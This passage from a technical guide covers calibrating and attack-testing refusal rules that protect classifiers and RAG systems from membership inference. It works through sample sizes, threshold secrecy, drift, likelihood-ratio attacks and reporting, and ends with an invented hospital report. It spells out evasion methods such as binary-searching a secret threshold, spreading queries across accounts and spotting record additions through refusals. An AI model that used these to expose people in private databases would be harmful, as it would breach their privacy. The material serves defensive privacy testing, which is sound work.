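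| Refusals allowed | Honest queries needed to support a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

The operator has to fix the sample size and the number of allowed refusals in advance. Adding queries until the result looks acceptable would make the stated confidence meaningless.

These calculations assume independent queries, an assumption that Tong and colleagues list as a limitation of their own method. Queries from the same person tend to be alike. In the extreme case, where the system treats all of a user's queries the same way, 299 queries from 15 people count as only 15 observations, which can show at best that the rate is below 18%. Sampling one query per user avoids the problem. If there are too few users for that, the operator should at least keep each person's queries together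 when splitting the data into calibration and confirmation sets.

#### Attack queries

Attack tests need large samples too. With 200 attack queries about members and 200 about non-members, the 95% margin of error for the advantage at the 1% threshold would be about ±0.07, nearly as large as the improvement from 0.60 to 0.52. With 2,000 of each, the margin would be about ±0.02.

True-positive rates at low false-positive rates are even harder to measure. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026) notes that a false-positive rate of 1% among 1,000 non-members depends on only ten of them. On an overfitted model, its confidence-based attack had an AUC of 0.943 but found 2.1% of members at that rate. Another attack, based on frequency bands, had an AUC of 0.735 but found 6.5%. The 6.5% is a rough estimate, but the reversed ranking shows that an operator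 might choose a different threshold depending on which measure they used.

Some members may also be exposed without appearing in the sample. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) calculates that an attack test on N training records can reliably detect a leak only if the leak affects more than about 3/N of all training records, even when the attack produces no false positives and identifies every exposed record it tests. A test on 300 members could therefore miss a leak that affects 1% of the database, which would be 1,000 people in a database of 100,000 patients.

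According to the same paper, choosing among several attacks or thresholds after seeing the results raises the real error rate. The best result in a sweep is partly due to luck, so the threshold that produced it will probably do worse on new data. The operator should fix the threshold before the confirmation test and, if the test fails, collect more data before trying another threshold.

### Secret and random thresholds

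Keeping the threshold secret gives limited protection. An attacker who can control a query's score can find the threshold by binary search, using the system's refusals to tell which half of the range contains it. If scores run from 0 to 1, ten queries locate a fixed threshold to within 0.001. The search is harder if the score depends on private documents or if the threshold changes with each query, as Mirabel's does, but these features also leak information.

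An operator should therefore test attacks as if the attacker knew the threshold, and treat secrecy as a minor extra protection. Publishing the rule lets users and auditors check it. However, a conformal threshold is the score of one real user's query, so publishing the exact value would disclose that score. Rounding the threshold up slightly avoids this and does not increase the benign rejection rate.

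A random threshold is harder for an attacker to locate, and can also produce a compromise between two fixed ones. Suppose the operator in the earlier example can accept a benign rejection rate of 3%. If the system uses the 1% threshold for half the queries and the 5% threshold for the rest, r1 becomes 0.885 and r0 becomes 0.575. The advantage is then about 0.32, as long as the attacker can't tell which threshold applied.

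If the threshold is chosen at random, the choice has to stay the same when someone repeats a query, as with random refusals. This leaves some records with the weaker protection permanently. The operator should calibrate with the randomness switched on, because choosing randomly between two thresholds does not give the same refusal rate as using their midpoint.

### Separate thresholds for different groups

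A single threshold can meet the overall limit and still refuse some users' honest queries far more often than others'. In the example with broad and specific questions, the conformal threshold of 0.742 refuses 1% of all honest queries, but 20% of questions about a single record and almost none of the broad ones.

Hendrickx and colleagues say separate thresholds are useful when a score is more reliable for some inputs than for others. For ordinary classifiers, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that a threshold for each class balanced errors and refusals better than Chow's single threshold when the estimated probabilities were inaccurate.

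Separate thresholds can let more attacks through. Refusing 1% of specific questions would require a threshold of about 0.816. If attack queries score 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the system would then refuse only 37% of them, compared with 88% at 0.742. The fairer threshold protects members less because honest questions about one record resemble attacks.

Groups should therefore depend on something an attacker can't choose, such as a verified job. A hospital could set a higher threshold for logged-in doctors than for the public. It should not set thresholds by the diagnosis in the matching record, because refusals could then reveal the diagnosis.

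Each group also needs its own calibration and confirmation data. With ten groups, even the simplest test for a rate below 1% would take 2,990 honest queries without a refusal. An operator with less data can use one threshold for all groups and report each group's refusal rate, although the rates for small groups will have wide margins of error.

### When queries or private data change

A fixed threshold can become unsuitable when the mix of queries changes. Suppose a new department joins the hospital in the earlier example and the share of questions about single records rises from 5% to 15%. The threshold of 0.742 would then reject 3% of honest queries instead of 1%.

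A rise in the refusal rate from 1% to 3% would be apparent quickly on a busy system. At 10,000 queries a day, a 1% rate means about 100 refusals, and independent queries would rarely produce more than 130, so a jump to 300 would be obvious. At 200 queries a day, refusals would rise from two to six, which could take several days to distinguish from chance.

More refusals may also mean more attacks. If the refusals are spread across many accounts, the honest traffic has probably changed, but if they cluster in a few accounts, the operator should investigate those accounts. The operator shouldn't recalibrate the threshold automatically on all incoming queries, because an attacker could gradually shift it by sending suitable ones. The operator should also investigate a drop in refusals, since attack queries may now be scoring below the threshold.

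The operator should fully recalibrate the threshold after replacing the model that calculates the scores or retraining a classifier, since retraining can change the classifier's confidence on every record. This should include repeating the attack tests as well as the benign ones, because a new threshold with the same benign rejection rate may give very different values of r1 and r0.

#### New and deleted records

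Adding documents to a RAG database gives each query more possible matches, so the highest similarity cannot fall and may rise. Refusals therefore become more common under a fixed threshold as the database grows. Mirabel's formula partly corrects for this because its threshold also depends on the number of documents and the spread of their similarities.

Recalculating the threshold does not stop an attacker from noticing when a record is added or deleted. Suppose an attacker sends the same question about a patient every week. If the system answers until March and then starts to refuse, the patient's record probably arrived in March. If it starts to answer again, the hospital may have deleted the record. Adding and deleting records in batches makes the timing less precise, but the attacker can still notice that something changed. A rejection rule that does not use the private data avoids this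 leak. Hiding the matching document without a visible refusal also avoids it, if the remaining documents give the same answer as before.

### When no threshold is acceptable

Sometimes the procedure should lead an operator not to use rejection. The clearest case is when every threshold within the limit on benign rejections gives attackers a greater advantage than they would have with no defence. Rejection may also reduce the advantage by too little. An operator who decided beforehand that the advantage must not exceed 0.2 would have to rule out both the 0.1% and the 1% thresholds in the example.

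A rule is also useless if it can't separate attacks from benign queries. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Mirabel flagged benign queries more often than queries from the mask-based attack. A different threshold might have done better, but at the one they used, refusing queries at random would have caught as many attack queries while refusing fewer benign ones.

Having too little data can also rule out rejection. A new service with 40 users cannot show that its benign rejection rate is below 1%, and a threshold borrowed from another service may work quite differently. The service could log which queries a rule would have refused, while still answering them, until it has enough queries to calibrate the threshold. Meanwhile, it needs another form of protection, such as restricting access to users whose identity it has verified.

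If rejection fails for any of these reasons, the operator of a RAG system can hide the matching document instead, and the operator of a trained model can use differentially private training. If confirming even one record's membership would do unacceptable harm, the operator should consider leaving that record out of the system, because the system will still answer some of the attacker's questions at any threshold that doesn't reject every query.

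## Testing the defence and reporting the result

An attack test has to run against the system users will query, with the rejection rule switched on. The attacker in the test should know how the rule works, because a real attacker may find out.

### An attacker who knows the rule

Aerni and colleagues showed how much the choice of attack can matter when they tested HAMP, a defence that trains a classifier to be less confident and then randomises its confidence scores while keeping the labels in the same order. A standard attack on the scores found 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A second attack, which ignored the scores and checked only whether the classifier labelled 18 versions of each image correctly, found almost three times as many.

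Their work on SELENA is more worrying for anyone building a rejection rule. SELENA first obtains predictions for each training record from models that did not train on it, and querying this first stage on a record directly gave an attacker no information. But the attacker could detect a mislabelled image by querying the image most similar to it, because some of the models that produced the prediction had trained on the mislabelled one. Similarly, a rule that rejects queries on a record may still allow queries on a near copy.

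The test therefore has to give the attacker the following options.

| The attacker may | So the test should |
|---|---|
| Know the rule and threshold | Design the attack around the rule, and tune it again for each threshold |
| Treat refusals as evidence | Record ⊥ as an output and include it in the attack's score |
| Repeat or reword a query | Allow as many attempts as the live service would, including after a wait |
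| Use several accounts | Split the queries among accounts, with the live service's limits on each |
| Ask about similar records | Include near copies of the target |
| Build reference systems | Put each one behind the same rule, with and without the target |
| Time the responses | Record how long answers and refusals take |

The attacker makes one decision about each record, so the evaluator should count records, however many queries each one takes. The evaluator should also state the attacker's budget, such as five queries from each of three accounts over a week.

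The test's own queries can trigger a detector that stores earlier queries. If the tester runs all the members first, the detector's memory will be in a different state when the non-members are run, and r1 and r0 will differ for reasons unrelated to membership. The tester should run members and non-members in random order and fill the memory with ordinary traffic before each trial.

### Refusals belong in the attack's score

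Scoring the attack only on answered queries, the way selective accuracy is measured for honest users, can hide nearly the whole leak.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the defence rejects 800 queries about members and 100 about non-members. Based on the answers to the remaining queries, the attacker classifies 110 of the 200 members and 450 of the 900 non-members as members.

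| How the tester treats refusals | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 55% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Counts each as a guess of "non-member" | 11% | 45% | −0.34 |
| Replaces each with a coin flip | 51% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Counts each as a guess of "member", and every answer as "non-member" | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |

The attacker can achieve an advantage of 0.70, but the first three methods make the defence look almost perfect. When Ko and colleagues tested PrivMon, they assumed that the attacker gives up after a refusal. This assumption can hide a leak in the same way.

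Leaving refused queries out of the evaluation can also make a defence look worse than it is. Refusing half of all queries at random, with no retries, halves an attack's advantage, but the advantage measured on the answered queries alone stays the same.

Measuring the attack at low false-positive rates needs care, because all refusals look alike to an attacker who sends one query per record. In the example, guessing that every refused target is a member gives a false-positive rate of 10%. To stay at 0.1%, the attacker can make that guess for a random 1% of the refused targets, which finds 0.8% of the members. The tester should report that figure rather than zero. An attacker who knows how often the rule refuses queries about each record can do much better.

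### Likelihood-ratio testing

The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues judges each record separately. For a target record x, the tester goes through four steps:

1. Train reference models on data similar to the private data, half of them with x and half without.
2. Take each model's confidence p in the correct label for x and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the scores roughly normal.
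3. Fit one normal curve to the scores from models trained with x, and another to the scores from the rest.
4. Query the real model about x, and divide the height of the first curve at its score by the height of the second.

A high ratio is evidence of membership. If both curves are accurate, no other test using the same score can find more members at the same false-positive rate.

Carlini and colleagues designed this for models that always answer, but refusals fit in easily. Let r1(x) be the share of reference models trained with x that refuse the query, and r0(x) the share of those trained without it. Let f₁ and f₀ be the curves fitted to the answered scores. The likelihood ratio is then

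- r1(x)/r0(x) for a refusal,
- (1 − r1(x))/(1 − r0(x)) × f₁(s)/f₀(s) for an answer with score s.

Suppose 24 of 32 models trained with x refuse the query, and 3 of 32 trained without it do. A refusal then multiplies the odds that x was a member by 8. An answer multiplies them by 0.28 before the attacker looks at the score.

If none of the 32 models without x refuses, the ratio for a refusal is infinite. A sample of 32 models is too small to support that ratio, so the tester should add a small amount, such as one half, to each count of refusals and answers. If the rule refuses low scores, the answered scores no longer follow a full normal curve, so the tester should fit a normal curve truncated at the threshold.

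For a RAG system, the reference systems can be copies of the database with and without the document being tested. These copies need no training, so an operator can test far more records.

### The 2026 re-examination

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argued that earlier tests had made the likelihood-ratio attack look too strong. The target models were overconfident on their training data, and the attackers set their thresholds using the target's own members. The tests also assumed equal numbers of members and non-members, and seldom checked whether repeating the attack would identify the same records.

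They trained 256 classifiers for each set-up and attacked each one using a threshold taken from the other 255. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 when the attacker aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Precision is the share of records the attacker labels as members that are members.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Members found | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
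| Original set-up | 93.6% | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| The same, starting from a pre-trained model | 97.0% | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

Better training reduced membership leakage and made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the measures against overfitting cut the share of members found from 15.8% to 3.1% and lowered accuracy by about one point. The thresholds for these shares were set on the target model itself.

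Precision in the first row is low entirely because members are rare, since precision was the same when the attacker set the threshold on the target. With less overfitting, thresholds also transferred less well between models. In the second row, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.19% and varied widely between models.

An operator should report the attack's results under two thresholds. A threshold fitted to the target shows how much the system could leak at worst, and one fitted to reference models shows what an outsider could expect to achieve.

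#### Repeating the test

Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack flagged 18,132 images in at least one run, but only 2,748 in all 12. Its ranking of images from most to least exposed was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs.

A single training run is therefore a poor way to choose which records need extra protection. But an attacker faces one deployed model, and Jebreel and Sánchez point out that variation between training runs does not make that model safe.

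They also found that, across 41 set-ups, the attack worked better when the model's average loss on new data was higher relative to its average loss on training data. Models with a ratio below 2 were much less exposed. An operator can monitor this ratio as a warning sign without running an attack, but it measures only the model and would not reveal a leak in the rejection rule.

### Rare members and false discoveries

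If a share π of the records an attacker tests are members, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. The same formula works for refusals, with r1 and r0 in their place. For example, the 89% chance of membership calculated earlier for a refused target, with r1 at 40% and r0 at 5%, falls to 7.5% if one in 100 targets is a member instead of half.

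Low precision gives the people named some deniability, but the attack can still do harm. A precision of 7.5% is more than seven times the starting chance, and an investigator could follow up the names by other means. The operator rarely knows π, and an attacker with inside knowledge can choose targets who are likely to be members, so results for several values of π, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, are more useful than results for one.

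An attacker can also choose the threshold to limit the share of wrong names, called the false discovery rate. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, turn each record's score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of known non-members that look at least as much like members. They then sort the p-values from lowest to highest. With n records and a target rate α, the attacker finds the largest rank m at which

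(n/m) × p₍ₘ₎ ≤ α,

and names the first m records.

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 records, and the 50th lowest p-value is 0.005. About five non-members would have p-values that low by chance, so if the attacker names the 50 records with the lowest p-values as members, about 10% of those names will be wrong. To name a single record under the same 10% error limit, the attacker would need a p-value of 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 known non-members for comparison.

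When Zhao and colleagues combined the method with the likelihood-ratio attack, set α to 15% and used records of which half were non-members, the false discovery rate was 14.5%. This exceeds the limit in their theorem, which is α times the share of non-members, or 7.5% here, although they present the result as agreeing with their guarantee. One of the theorem's assumptions may therefore have failed, most likely the assumption that non-members score the same on the attacker's own models as on the target.

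When used to test a defence, the method estimates how many members an attacker could name with at most one name in ten wrong, a result that people outside the field can understand. The tester knows who the members are, so they should check the actual error rate instead of relying on the theorem.

### The most exposed records

A true-positive rate is an average over members, even when it is measured at a low false-positive rate, so it can be low when one member has no privacy at all. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a dataset of 50,000 records, an attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by only about 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass any test that averaged over the dataset.

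A rejection rule could reveal one patient's membership by refusing questions about that patient only when they are in the database. In a test on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the rejection rates for the two groups (r1 and r0) would differ by at most 0.01 percentage points.

In real models too, some images are more exposed than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure the exposure of each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found about 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time when that image was a member.

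Few operators can train 20,000 models. They can train fewer if they plant records that are likely to be highly vulnerable to the attack, such as images with random wrong labels, and score the attack only on those. Aerni and colleagues planted 500 such records. They trained 64 models and included a random half of the planted records in each one's training data. That gave about 16,000 tests on non-members, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the attack could wrongly label about 16 of them as members.

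The right records to plant depend on the defence. Against SELENA, the attack found 13.8% of mislabelled images, but 52.7% when the tester had also added a copy of each image to the pool of possible training records. For a rule that measures closeness to private documents, a good choice would be an invented document unlike any other, because its match would stand out most. For a low-confidence rule, a good choice would be records that other models find hard. Nobody has a systematic way to find the worst case, so a good result on one kind of planted record is weak evidence about other kinds.

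### A baseline that is equally useful

The table compares four of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues tested with their tuned DP-SGD models. RelaxLoss stops the model from fitting its training data too closely, and DFKD trains a second model on synthetic images. The last two columns give the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack on planted records was also better adapted to HAMP, so not all of the increase there comes from the choice of records.

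| Defence | Test accuracy | Random records | Planted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, most noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DFKD looked safest of the four on random records but was nearly the worst on planted ones. DP-SGD protected the planted records far better at 88% and 91% accuracy, even with ε in the thousands or higher. But at 92% it protected them less well than SELENA, which was also more accurate. Comparisons are therefore fair only between systems that are about equally useful. All of these results come from one set of images.

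To test a system that refuses queries, the operator should tune the baseline to answer the same share of all honest queries correctly as that system does, then run the same attacks on both, using the same planted records.

Opinions differ on how important DP-SGD is. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts the criticism by Aerni and colleagues and calls differential privacy a reasonable defence when tuned for practical use. Jebreel and Sánchez think it may be unnecessary for models that generalise well enough.

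The researchers' averages can't show whether good training leaves a few people exposed, because the researchers planted no vulnerable records. Some of their other results suggest that it does. For each of 401 CIFAR-10 images, there was at least one run out of 12 in which the attack detected the image in at least half of the 128 models trained on it, with no false positives in the 128 models trained without it. No image met that standard in all 12 runs.

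Their work adds a second baseline, the same model without the rejection rule but trained with proper measures against overfitting. If better training alone removes most of the leak, the operator should credit the rule only with any further reduction.

### What official guidance asks for

In its report on adversarial machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) recommends testing privacy empirically to complement the theoretical analysis of private training. Testers can use membership inference for this, and planting highly exposed records may give better estimates of the leak. In discussing attempts to copy a model, NIST also warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. It does not apply this warning to membership inference.

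In Europe, the question arises when a developer claims that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), tells the EU's data protection authorities how to assess that claim. The chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, should be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. A low average risk would not meet that standard if some people remained exposed.

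According to the opinion, measures on a model's outputs, which would include a rejection rule, might make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but they may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. Successful tests against well-known attacks, including membership inference, are evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

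According to the EDPB, the documentation should ideally include the threat model, the measures taken, and the test results, along with who ran the tests, when, how and to what extent. Those who deploy the model, or the people whose data it used, should receive information on any remaining risks. The EDPB describes its list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

### What to report

A reader can judge a rejection rule only if the report includes:

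- the rule and everything it uses, including private records, account histories and hidden scores;
- how the operator chose the threshold, and on which data;
- the benign, member and non-member rejection rates, each given separately;
- coverage and selective accuracy together, with the share of all honest queries answered correctly;
- the attack's success with and without the rule at a low false-positive rate, counting refusals as outputs, and the attacker's knowledge, queries and accounts;
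- the same results for the most exposed records and for an equally useful baseline;
- a confidence interval for every rate, calculated by resampling whole users or records;
- results for each group of users and each type of record;
- curves across thresholds.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate on logarithmic scales. On a linear scale, false-positive rates below 1% occupy only the first hundredth of the axis.

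#### An example report

The hospital, system and figures in this example are invented. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and "members found" means the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | RAG assistant that answers from 50,000 private case reports |
| Rule | Refuses a query if it and the account's last 20 queries are too alike in subject |
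| Inputs | The query and the account's own earlier queries; no private reports |
| Threshold | 9,950th lowest of 9,999 honest scores from March; limit on benign rejections set beforehand at 1% |
| Honest test data | One query from each of 4,000 users in April |
| Benign rejection rate | 0.5% (0.3–0.8%) |
| By user group | Doctors 0.9% (0.5–1.4%); researchers 0.2% (0.0–0.6%); students 0% (0–0.7%) |
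| Coverage and selective accuracy | 99.5% and 90.0% (89.1–90.9%) |
| Honest queries answered correctly | 90.0% without the rule, 89.6% with it |
| Attack | Five natural questions per report; 2,000 members and 20,000 non-members; attacker knows the rule and threshold |
| Rejection rates, one account | r1 48.2% (47.3–49.1%); r0 47.9% (47.6–48.2%) |
| Rejection rates, five accounts | r1 and r0 both 0.5% |
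| Members found, no rule | 40% (36–44%) |
| Members found, one account | 12% (10–15%) |
| Members found, five accounts | 39% (35–43%) |
| Rare-disease reports | 63% with no rule; 24% with one account; 62% with five |
| Precision if 1% are members | 80% with no rule; 55% with one account; 80% with five |
| Baseline | Hiding the closest report, tuned to answer 89.6% of honest queries correctly: 9% of members found (7–11%) with five accounts |

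The full report would plot the results for every threshold. A few points from the curves are enough to show their shape.

| Benign rejection rate | Members found, one account | Members found, five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no rule) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 40% |
| 0.5% (chosen) | 12% | 39% |
| 2% | 6% | 38% |

If the hospital had tested only an attacker with one account, the rule would have seemed to remove most of the leak with few drawbacks. An attacker who asks each question from a different account avoids the rule almost entirely, and a stricter threshold barely helps. Doctors also lose more answers than other users, probably because they often ask several questions about one case. Based on these figures, the hospital should hide the closest report instead. It could still consider the rule if it could ensure that nobody had more than one account, but even then the attack would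 find about a quarter of the rare-disease reports.
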